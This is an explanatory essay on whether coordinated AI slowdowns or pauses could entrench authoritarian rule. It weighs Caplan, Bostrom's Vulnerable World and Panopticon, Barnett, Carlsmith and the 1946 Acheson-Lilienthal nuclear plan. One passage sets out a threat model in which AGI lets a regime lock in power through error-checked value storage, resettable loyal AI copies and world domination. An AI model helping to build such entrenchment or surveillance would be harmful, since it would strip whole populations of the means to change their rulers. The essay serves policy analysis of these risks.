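# Could slowing AI lead to lasting authoritarian rule? Lock-in risk from coordinated delay

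## What lock-in means and how a slowdown could lead to it

A slowdown is any deliberate delay of AI development, from a slower pace to a full halt. A pause is a temporary halt to a defined kind of development. An indefinite pause has no end date and lifts only when some condition is met. Most proposals target frontier models, the ones at or near the highest capability of their time, because supporters fear these may lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks and that people might fail to control. A delay would allow more time to work on that problem. But someone would have to enforce it against companies and governments with strong reasons to continue, and critics doubt that an authority strong enough to do so would ever give up its power. Supporters reply that an unrestrained race would also concentrate power.

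Both sides fear lock-in, in which a state of the world, such as one regime's rule, becomes so stable that later generations cannot realistically change it. Writers on the long-term future use the word in several ways. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the future as locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before and much less so afterwards. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel had earlier tied the word to a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, whose values in his case never change. Under the 2023 definition, human extinction counts as lock-in. That is consistent, but it would partly settle the argument about slowdowns by definition, since any delay that made extinction less likely would to that extent reduce "lock-in", whatever its political effects. Defining lock-in by what later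 generations can still change keeps the risk of extinction separate from the risk of lasting authoritarian rule.

Entrenchment is more limited than lock-in and much more common. It happens when a power granted for a limited purpose outlasts that purpose or spreads beyond it. A tax or a police power can stay entrenched for decades while voters, courts or rivals are still able to undo it, and lock-in begins when they no longer can.

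### Totalitarian rule, authoritarian rule and regulation

A totalitarian government seeks control over nearly all of public and private life and tolerates no independent centre of power. An authoritarian government is also undemocratic but seeks less control. The Spanish political scientist Juan Linz, who lived under Franco, did much to distinguish the two. According to Persuasion's *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators*, Linz saw that Franco's Spain was not a democracy but was very different from Hitler's Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union, and that most undemocratic governments resemble Franco's.

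In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan distinguishes totalitarian from authoritarian rule by its aims. On his account, totalitarian rulers set out to remake human nature, and this aim led to the single party, the all-embracing ideology, the police terror and the command of press, army and economy. China after Mao moved from totalitarian to authoritarian rule, he argues, while remaining a dictatorship. Caplan also remarks that authoritarian rule has been quite durable. This matters because even a regime that let people trade and worship as they pleased could lock in if nobody could ever replace it.

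Ordinary regulation also restricts freedom, so a loss of freedom alone does not distinguish a licensing office from a tyranny. A better test is what else the office controls. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses slowdowns in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aeroplanes without building any and leaves room for more than one manufacturer. A regulator of this kind can allow or stop an activity but does not own what it regulates, and a legislature can change its powers.

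### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

War ended Nazi Germany after twelve years. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan sees every reason to think that a less aggressive foreign policy would have left him dictator for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but succession undid their systems. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. His successors silenced talk of the Party's mistakes without returning to mass murder. By 1985 the leadership had aged so much that it turned to the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping took power soon after Mao's death and began dismantling Maoism from the top.

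These regimes ended because their own leaders gave up on the system, and hardship does not explain why they did. Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan's explanation is that the leaders could see that freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this first-hand. A regime could keep its future leaders from making that comparison by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it would then stop borrowing ideas and fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves.

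A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma. Its elite would have no better-off neighbour, and it could stagnate without losing to anybody. A world divided among a few totalitarian blocs would get some of the same protection. This is why Caplan regards world government as the most dangerous political development, even though he expects any such government to begin democratically. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the volume, suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might guard against tyranny better than the present system does. Bostrom had also raised the possibility, in his 2006 paper *What is a Singleton?*, that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc subjugate the others. Caplan answered that a democratic world state would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, with no outside world left as a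 safety valve. He added that modern communications would stop any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to subjugate the others.

The historical evidence is thin. Caplan himself says that the collapse of the Soviet bloc is basically one observation. Succession may also matter less for dictatorships in general than for his cases. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have held power only about four years longer if nobody aged, apparently because most dictators lose power for other reasons first.

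Caplan nevertheless put numbers on his fear, though he admitted they were guesses. He gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. For these figures to be consistent, he must have put the chance of a single world state at 20 per cent or less, because a quarter of that chance cannot exceed the overall 5 per cent. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate is 3 per cent if parents keep the choice and 10 per cent if governments regulate it extensively.

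It is unclear how strongly this counts against an AI treaty. A treaty doesn't reduce the number of countries, so the low figure seems to apply. But Caplan worries that international bodies could gradually gain power. He imagines that a global environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy and might grow into a political union. An inspectorate for AI chips would start with a narrower brief, but that brief would widen as more of the economy came to depend on AI. Caplan also warns that the risk rises whenever a large movement believes that a grave danger demands great sacrifices, and he thinks history shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Yet he grants that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. Much of his disagreement with supporters of a slowdown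 is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

### How AI could make a regime last

Caplan doubts that better surveillance, the most obvious way for technology to prolong tyranny, would do much. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its population in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, and he worries more about technology that could identify them or keep a leader alive indefinitely.

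Finnveden and colleagues describe a stronger form of lock-in, in which the regime no longer needs a human party. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument has three steps.

Lock-in requires the founders' aims to survive without distortion. Digital storage makes this possible. If a system keeps many copies of its data and uses the version that most copies agree on, the chance that random damage corrupts the record falls exponentially with the number of copies. Error-checked computation requires only modestly more operations, with a task of *w* operations growing to a number proportional to *w* log *w*. An AI system trained on the founders' aims could also answer questions they never considered, which a written constitution cannot do.

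The regime then needs soldiers and officials who stay loyal, and AI systems could replace the people in those roles. The regime could test these systems in simulation, reset them often to an earlier state, and have many copies vote on hard decisions. It could also forbid the kinds of reasoning that might change the systems' values.

Finally, the regime has to survive its enemies. If it already dominates the world militarily and economically, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or becoming rival powers.

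Together, these conditions would remove the threats to authoritarian rule that Caplan finds in history. AI systems that do not age would remove the succession problem, an army without human soldiers would remove the risk of a coup, and a world without rivals would remove both the risk of invasion and the unflattering comparison with other countries. But the claim is about what would be feasible, and it depends on demanding conditions. Somebody must first solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals. In the version that Finnveden and colleagues describe, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers also agree to set up the institution. They call the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, and the argument about loyalty less certain. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions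 of years, since it could stagnate.

Autocrats today have no such tools, and the ones they do have make mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* in the *Journal of Democracy*, describe an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. The problem is worse when threats are rare. Suppose a country of ten million adults contains a thousand plotters, and a system catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everybody else. It flags 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. More data can reduce the errors, but citizens adapt by wearing masks and using coded language, and local officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them.

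Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the result to be "threshold whiplash", cycles of tightening followed by abrupt loosening. Their example is China's zero-covid policy, which local officials enforced rigidly for nearly three years until protests spread across the country in November 2022. Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December. A powerful state had misjudged how much control people would bear. The case is weaker evidence about lasting rule, because the Communist Party stayed in power after the policy ended. The dilemma also constrains a government that needs its subjects' cooperation, which the regime imagined by Finnveden and colleagues would not. The *Journal of Democracy* article seems the better guide to the AI of the next few years, but it does not refute an argument that assumes AGI.

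### Kinds of slowdown

A company can slow down alone, either by using its lead over competitors to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", or by dropping out of the race. Neither gives anyone power over anyone else, but the delay from burning a lead lasts only as long as the lead does, and if a company drops out, the others carry on without it.

Several companies can agree to hold back together. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* sorts slowdowns by whom they affect and points out that such an agreement reaches only companies already worried about the risk. Domestic law binds every company in a country, worried or not, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about it because states have long experience of stopping companies from doing dangerous things.

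There is no world government, so a slowdown across borders needs either a treaty or a country strong enough to impose one. The models for a treaty are arms-control agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which depend on verification, the means (such as inspections) by which parties check that the others comply. As an example of an imposed slowdown, Carlsmith cites a 2024 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a coalition of democracies gains military superiority through AI, blocks its adversaries' access to chips, and offers a share of the benefits to countries that support it. In practice the two approaches overlap, since a treaty may rest on threats and a dominant coalition may prefer to bargain.

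How much force a treaty needs depends on what its parties believe. In a simple model by Carlsmith, two rival countries can each rush to build ASI. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, your country does better to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that. Two governments that accept these numbers mainly need assurance that the other is holding back, which inspections can provide. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever the others do, so only pressure will stop it.

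### Three routes from a slowdown to lock-in

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes two steps to lasting totalitarian rule. A regime must first dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself by eliminating outside competition, resistance and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to completing both steps, but a slowdown could help one do so in three ways.

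The authority that enforces the slowdown may abuse its power. An inspectorate able to override great powers on AI would be a new kind of institution, and whoever captured it would already have much of the dominance needed for lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant actor could begin by securing itself for a few decades and extend the period later. They list central enforcement of international agreements among the requirements of a stable order that take largely the same effort however long the order lasts. Once a society has met those requirements, making the order last longer might take little extra effort. However, their argument presupposes AGI, which an authority that halts AI for everyone, itself included, would not have. They allow that lesser AI or other technologies might be enough, but a halt with no exemption for the enforcer still looks safer in this respect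 than one that lets the enforcer continue developing AI.

A slowdown may put control of AI in one place, because someone has to decide when development can resume. Carlsmith calls this concentration of power his most salient concern about slowdowns doing net harm. Within a country, a company can show its secrets to a regulator that is not in the race, but rival states have no such neutral party. If the United States had to prove its next model safe to a body with Chinese staff, it would assume that its methods had leaked. The states could respond by moving all permitted frontier development into a single national or international project, or one state could keep the decision to itself and enforce it on the others. Either way, the body that gives permission would also hold the technology, unlike an aviation safety regulator. According to Forethought's *International AI projects should promote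 differential AI development*, existing proposals for an international project usually put all frontier development inside it. Forethought instead proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability of AI to do AI research.

A slowdown may cause freer countries to fall behind authoritarian ones. A democracy's regulations on its own companies don't bind companies elsewhere, and an international pause gives the laggards time to catch up, perhaps using the leaders' methods if safety reviews require sharing them. Carlsmith thinks that people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off, though he notes that an agreement could in principle freeze everyone in place. This route to lock-in is serious because, in Caplan's history, free neighbours wore the old regimes down, and an authoritarian state with a decisive military lead could remove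 such a neighbour without having to become more prosperous than it.

Guarding against one of these dangers can increase another. Strict worldwide enforcement keeps authoritarian states from pulling ahead, but it also creates the authority that would be most valuable to seize. A company that slows down on its own creates no such authority, but its competitors are not obliged to slow down too.

### What decides which route is open

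How much surveillance a slowdown needs depends on what it has to stop and how visible that is. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. That compute currently comes from specialised chips made by a handful of suppliers and housed in large data centres that draw a lot of electricity. A rule can therefore apply only above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold, and leave small users alone. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, happens out of sight. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a fraction *s* of the leader's compute would match a leader standing still after 8 × log₂(1/*s*) months, which is a little over two years for a tenth of the compute and about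 four and a half for a hundredth. These figures are pessimistic because progress would probably slow during a pause. Carlsmith concludes that controls on compute could hold for a few years at least, and that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no one was doing secret research would be "extremely scary in itself".

Whose freedom a slowdown restricts depends partly on what it regulates. A rule on giant data centres would affect the few firms that own them, while a rule against ideas would affect every researcher with a computer. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked what people would rather lose if inspectors wanted to search their freezers for anthrax: "Sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life?" Caplan called this best-case thinking because it assumes that the inspectors would only ever look for anthrax.

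To check the authority's power, Carlsmith suggests splitting oversight among several independent bodies and requiring them to work in the open. Such checks work best when they do not depend on the authority's consent. A court offers little protection if the authority can abolish it. Member states are a stronger check if they can leave the agreement and still defend themselves, but this also makes the slowdown easier to break.

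The last thing to settle is how the measure ends. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it, so the burden falls on those who want to keep it, whereas an indefinite pause puts the burden on those who want it lifted. With an indefinite pause, the condition for lifting it and the choice of who judges whether it has been met may matter more than anything else in the text. Carlsmith objects to conditions such as a formal proof of safety, because delay is also dangerous and the decision should weigh the benefits of another year against its risks. A condition that nobody can meet would also keep the enforcers in office permanently. Ending a pause too abruptly carries a different risk, known as an overhang, in which chips and methods that went unused during the pause accumulate and allow a sudden jump in capability when it lifts. This is a legitimate reason to extend a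 pause, but officials could also use it as a pretext.

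## The claim that a permanent halt needs worldwide surveillance

A rule about giant data centres affects few people, but some critics of an indefinite pause argue that as dangerous AI became cheaper to build, the rule would have to cover smaller and smaller computers, and eventually everyone who owned one. The argument draws on Nick Bostrom's work on dangerous inventions in general.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls can't be put back, because a technology can't be un-invented. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

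His main illustration is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, so governments can limit bombs by controlling the material. If the easy method had worked, governments would have had to shut physics departments or confiscate glass and batteries, and he thinks many cities would have been destroyed anyway. Advanced AI chips are currently hard to produce, as plutonium is, so governments can limit them too, and the dispute over surveillance is largely about whether this will last.

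Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, so that many act out of self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

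He sees little hope of changing motives enough to matter, which leaves two general remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual from carrying out a highly illegal act. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to.

The remedy depends on who can do the damage. If one person with a home laboratory could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to watch its citizens closely, and some authority would have to compel the states that refused. If instead a new weapon rewarded whichever state struck first, watching citizens would do little good. Bostrom suggests it might even do harm, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax and conscript effectively. He groups the race to build superintelligence with the second kind of danger. In his example, a leading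 developer must choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. An agreement among a few powerful parties could solve that problem. Surveillance of individuals matters for AI only if individuals can build the dangerous systems themselves.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with multidirectional cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Somebody who ignores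 repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them, and both software and human overseers monitor the officers.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, such a system could cover everyone in the world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1 per cent of world output at purchasing-power parity and slightly over at market exchange rates. He adds that savings on ordinary policing, courts and prisons might offset the cost. The $140 figure is hypothetical, and he doesn't claim that anyone could build the system for that price today.

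Bostrom also doesn't recommend building the surveillance system. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose, and he leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He concludes that protection against black balls is one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, and that its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He explicitly declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against, and he lists some of those. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or allow an intolerant majority to impose its views on every part of life. A world government would be a single point of failure, since a bad one might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Caplan has a similar worry about a world without free neighbours.

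A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread Bostrom, who calls mass surveillance necessary only given a particular kind of black ball. The correction is fair but omits his point about timing. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning. Bostrom therefore says that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the discovery, perhaps on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch the system on. Requiring permission from several independent bodies before it could operate might reduce the risk. He also suggests that a well-meant system built in calm times could forestall a worse one built in a crisis, but he gives no historical example.

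### From a pause to a police state

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), applies this picture to AI. He wrote the essay for an online debate about pausing AI, and by an indefinite pause he means legal restrictions with no fixed end date that hold back the spread of advanced AI for at least ten years longer than a free market would. He put the chance of such restrictions at between 10 and 50 per cent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

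1. Training advanced AI will keep getting cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and better methods reduce the amount of it needed. Barnett thinks that training human-level AI should eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023.
2. Such an AI may eventually run on small machines. The human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 12 watts, which proves that human intelligence does not require a data centre. A trained AI would also be cheap to copy.
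3. The rewards for breaking the ban would be enormous. A country that did so might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, where the gains from defecting are far smaller.
4. A lasting ban would therefore have to cover hardware and research everywhere. Small teams and published papers produce much of the progress in algorithms, so enforcement would mean policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech.
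5. Only a strong global regime, probably a world government, could do all this, and creating it might require war against countries that refused to join.

Barnett concludes that a global police state is plausibly the only way to sustain a pause "for more than a few decades". He says this is uncertain, and he doesn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. Like Caplan, he would accept one as the lesser evil if catastrophe were clearly imminent. But in 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that it was, partly because GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to understand most of the nuances of human morality.

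His premises are not equally strong. The brain shows that an efficient general intelligence is physically possible, but not how soon engineers could build one that runs on a laptop, or whether they could do so during a ban. He also assumes that hardware prices would keep falling at the old rate during a ban. He imagines a ban that raises the cost of making chips by 1,000 per cent and says that a decade of ordinary progress might cancel the increase. The arithmetic is right, since it takes about three and a half halvings of cost, or seven to ten years, to cancel an elevenfold rise. But a ban that made chips so expensive would also shrink the market that pays for better ones.

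The premise about research is harder to dismiss, because people can develop algorithms without a factory. Carlsmith, however, distinguishes a government policing its own territory from one checking on a rival. Governments already forbid some research on chemical and biological weapons, and he expects that a serious national ban on AI research would deter most people even if it didn't catch everyone. Between rivals the problem is trust, since the United States might satisfy itself that China was building no new data centres and still be unable to rule out a secret government research programme. If so, a treaty most needs a way to monitor governments, and putting a neck camera on every citizen would be a poor way to do that because those same governments would run the cameras.

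The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who took part in the same debate, draws a stronger conclusion and opposes a pause. She thinks governments are unlikely ever to agree on a global pause that achieves its aims. She also argues that enforcing one would require global governance that greatly increases the risk of permanent tyranny, which she regards as an existential catastrophe in itself. She refers readers to Barnett for the details, so her second claim is not independent support for his. Her two objections also weaken each other somewhat. If a global pause is very unlikely, campaigning for one adds little to the risk of global tyranny, though it might still produce a patchy pause that fails for the reasons she gives.

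The investor Peter Thiel has brought a version of the argument to a much larger audience. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said that people's default answer to existential risks is world government. For AI, he said, this would mean a single authority that controlled all the computers and logged every keystroke, and he wondered whether that would be worse than the risk it was meant to prevent. Thiel moves directly from controlling compute to logging keystrokes, whereas in Barnett's version the costs have to fall a long way first, so it matters how quickly they fall.

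### How quickly a ban would have to reach small computers

Suppose training a dangerous AI takes a thousand advanced chips for a month. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 could do, the total is about 10²⁴ operations, the same as Barnett's figure for human-level AI. If better methods halve the compute needed every *T* months, then after *T* × log₂(*N*) months one chip will be able to do a task that now takes *N* chips, in the same running time. For a thousand chips, that is about ten halvings, or 10*T* months.

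The eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who give a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold gain each year, or a halving every 4.6 months, but this later estimate is very uncertain. The table also shows how long a secret project would take to catch up at each of these rates.

| Fall in compute needed | Project with 10% of the leader's compute catches up | Project with 1% catches up | 1,000-chip task fits on one chip |
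|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years | 11.6 years |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold gain each year | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

These periods are short by the standards of international politics. A treaty that covered only clusters of a thousand chips or more could, on the central estimate, miss a dangerous project on a single chip in under seven years. To prevent this, Carlsmith suggests tightening the limits on compute over time. But a limit that falls a thousandfold in under seven years no longer applies only to a few large companies. This is the best version of Barnett's argument, because officials could create a police state without planning to, just by keeping the original rule effective.

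However, the estimate depends heavily on the starting point. If the dangerous task takes a million chips today, the central estimate is about 13 years instead of 6.6. The single chip in the table is also a specialised data-centre chip, and a laptop with a hundredth of its speed would not be able to do the task until 4.4 years later.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the trend would continue at all. Researchers made the measured gains while companies were spending more on AI every year and running larger experiments. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow algorithmic progress, because fewer people would work on it, with less compute for testing ideas. If progress ran at half its former speed, the thousand-chip task could be done on a single chip after about 13 years, and at a quarter of the speed it would take nearly 27. Some improvements may also help large training runs much more than small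 ones, so the gains might not carry all the way down to one chip. But Carlsmith also warns that AI systems able to do AI research could make progress faster than it has ever been. A pause would have much less time if it began after such systems were widely available.

So the arithmetic gives some support to Barnett's claim that a ban lasting several decades would have to deal with small computers, but it doesn't show that this would require watching people. If the authorities know where the specialised chips are and can stop unregistered ones from leaving the factory, they can enforce much of a ban without monitoring what anybody types. How long that would be enough depends on how much dangerous work people could do on chips already in private hands, or on ordinary processors that no treaty would count.

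### Whether societies would give up the pause first

A commenter on Barnett's essay accepts for the sake of argument that an indefinite pause would require totalitarianism, but denies that this makes totalitarianism much more likely. He says people and states would almost certainly rather end the pause. He finds it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes, or submitting to other states that demanded it.

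Barnett replies that totalitarian government is a realistic possibility. About 26 per cent of the world's population lives in closed autocracies, and Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China were among the most influential states of the last century. He also objects to campaigning for a bad policy in the hope that it will fail in a useful way. His figures show that many people live under severe dictatorships, but they don't show that the remaining countries would accept one to enforce a ban on AI. On this point the commenter's argument seems stronger.

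His reply is weaker if the change comes gradually. Bostrom describes how a society might drift towards full surveillance because each step is convenient, until only "one more turn of the screw" separates it from the Panopticon. He also expects that if a few cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If a limit on compute fell a little every year, voters would never face a single choice between the pause and their freedom, and after an AI disaster they might be willing to give up a great deal at once. The ban would be easiest to enforce in states that already monitor their citizens closely, so it might survive there after democracies had abandoned it.

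If the commenter is right that governments will give up before the measures become oppressive, the pause fails, which is little comfort to anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Barnett similarly says that his argument works either as a claim that an indefinite pause is infeasible or as a claim about the harm of trying. But for the narrower question of lasting authoritarian rule, these outcomes are very different, and infeasibility is the reassuring one.

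### A pause of a few years

Barnett's conclusion is about pauses that last for decades. He says he is quite uncertain about the drawbacks and benefits of a brief one. Carlsmith expects controls on compute to hold for at least a few years. He thinks those years would also be the most valuable for safety research, because researchers could make the easier discoveries first.

Carlsmith uses a simple calculation to estimate how long a delay is worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, another year of delay would be worthwhile if safety research during that year cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or the lives of present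 people. He finds it easy to believe that research could achieve this each year for several years, though maybe not for decades. He reports that a 2026 analysis by Bostrom, which considers only people now alive, also favours a delay of perhaps a few years at most.

If these estimates are roughly right, the slowdown that does the most for safety would end before the need for surveillance became severe. The estimates are based on the assumption that governments could start and stop a pause rationally, but Barnett doubts they would end one. Regulators might demand proof that a new system was safe, and he doesn't expect companies to be able to provide it in six months or even in decades. The risk of an overhang would give regulators another reason to wait. He points to Germany, which suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and eventually phased it out.

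The German case shows that a temporary restriction can become permanent. But Germany could close its reactors without putting its citizens under surveillance, because nobody can run a nuclear power station in secret. Barnett's other examples have not required a police state either. Governments suspended above-ground nuclear tests in 1958 and banned them by treaty in 1963, and many countries have long-standing bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit. Atmospheric tests are easy to detect, and cloning offers most people little reward. An occasional violation of a cloning ban is also tolerable, since one cloned child would not endanger everyone else.

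A ban on AI would differ from these if dangerous systems became cheap, easy to hide and very profitable. The enforcement needed would also depend on how much damage a single violation could do. If one superintelligence anywhere would be fatal, the ban would have to be almost perfect, and the last few violators would be the hardest to find. If the main danger came from large projects with enough computing power to outmatch everyone else's defences, governments could leave small violations to ordinary police work.

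### Whether a halt could last for ever

A halt would also face constant pressure to end. Carlsmith doubts that one could last several decades, because many countries and groups could build AI and a new government might withdraw from the agreement. Barnett also thinks a truly permanent halt is not particularly plausible. He imagines a stable world regime under which, over centuries, people come to see technological stagnation as natural, until some other disaster kills them.

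The authority that enforced a halt might outlast it. Barnett expects the distrust and corruption of the pause years to persist after the pause ends, and compares this with Germany, where voters in the formerly communist east remained more likely to support socialist politicians long after reunification. The comparison is weak evidence for lock-in because the East German state and its secret police disappeared, even though attitudes persisted. However, a freer neighbour helped to end them, and a worldwide enforcement body would have no such neighbour.

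Another difficulty for Barnett's argument is that a world without a pause might also need surveillance. One supporter of a moratorium points out in the comments that even after researchers learn to build safe AI, other people will still be able to build unsafe AI, so he expects some restrictions to be permanent. Bostrom presented the Panopticon, together with global governance, as a way to make it safe for research to continue, not as a way to stop technology.

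If one person with a cheap computer could eventually train an AI capable of killing millions, a world that never paused would also have to choose between watching everyone and accepting the danger, probably sooner. But it might have better defences by then. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends once defences become good enough and affordable, and more advanced AI could help develop them. The need for surveillance is therefore a reason against a halt only to the extent that the halt would delay those defences more than it delayed the threat.

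## The Baruch Plan and nuclear controls since 1946

The nearest precedent for a world authority over a dangerous technology is a plan for nuclear energy that governments debated in 1946. That January, five months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control the new weapon. The US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official, to prepare for the talks, and the committee appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The five wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which recommended that an international body own and run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. The document became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal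 report.

### Why the consultants preferred ownership to policing

In 1946 the consultants unanimously rejected the idea they had started from, which was to let each country keep its own nuclear industry, have it promise not to make bombs, and send inspectors to check. Most of the steps from uranium ore to a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have had to work out what the operators of a lawful plant intended.

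The consultants also disliked what such inspectors would have to do to people. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to check individuals as well as instruments and accounts, question people of any rank, and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They doubted that good scientists would take a job looking for bad faith, and without them the agency would not recognise new methods of cheating. Each inspection would also openly challenge a nation's honesty, and suspicion of a neighbour was itself a motive to start a secret programme.

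International ownership would make the inspectors' task much simpler. If only an international Atomic Development Authority could lawfully mine uranium or build a separation plant, anyone else's mine or plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. In the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the consultants conceded that thorough inspection of a whole national industry would be "an unbearable burden", and said they expected to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. Even so, the Authority's geologists would have a permanent right to enter and resurvey any region, though the consultants hoped the geologists would use this right less as they ruled areas out.

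This meant accepting a very powerful Authority. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, the refineries, the large reactors and the separation plants, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Countries and companies could run smaller reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority in a "denatured" form that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, because only the best-informed agency could tell where the dangerous activities began. If it discovered that some other material was dangerous, governments would have to extend the controls.

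Entrenchment could plausibly begin this way, because the officials who knew most about new dangers would belong to the organisation that gained power whenever they found one. The consultants partly recognised this problem. They wanted the Authority's charter to define dangerous activities as precisely as possible, and they asked which later changes should need member states' consent, but they left the answer to negotiators. They also set no date for the Authority to end, although one of the Acheson-Lilienthal report's criteria was that the system should be able to contract as well as expand.

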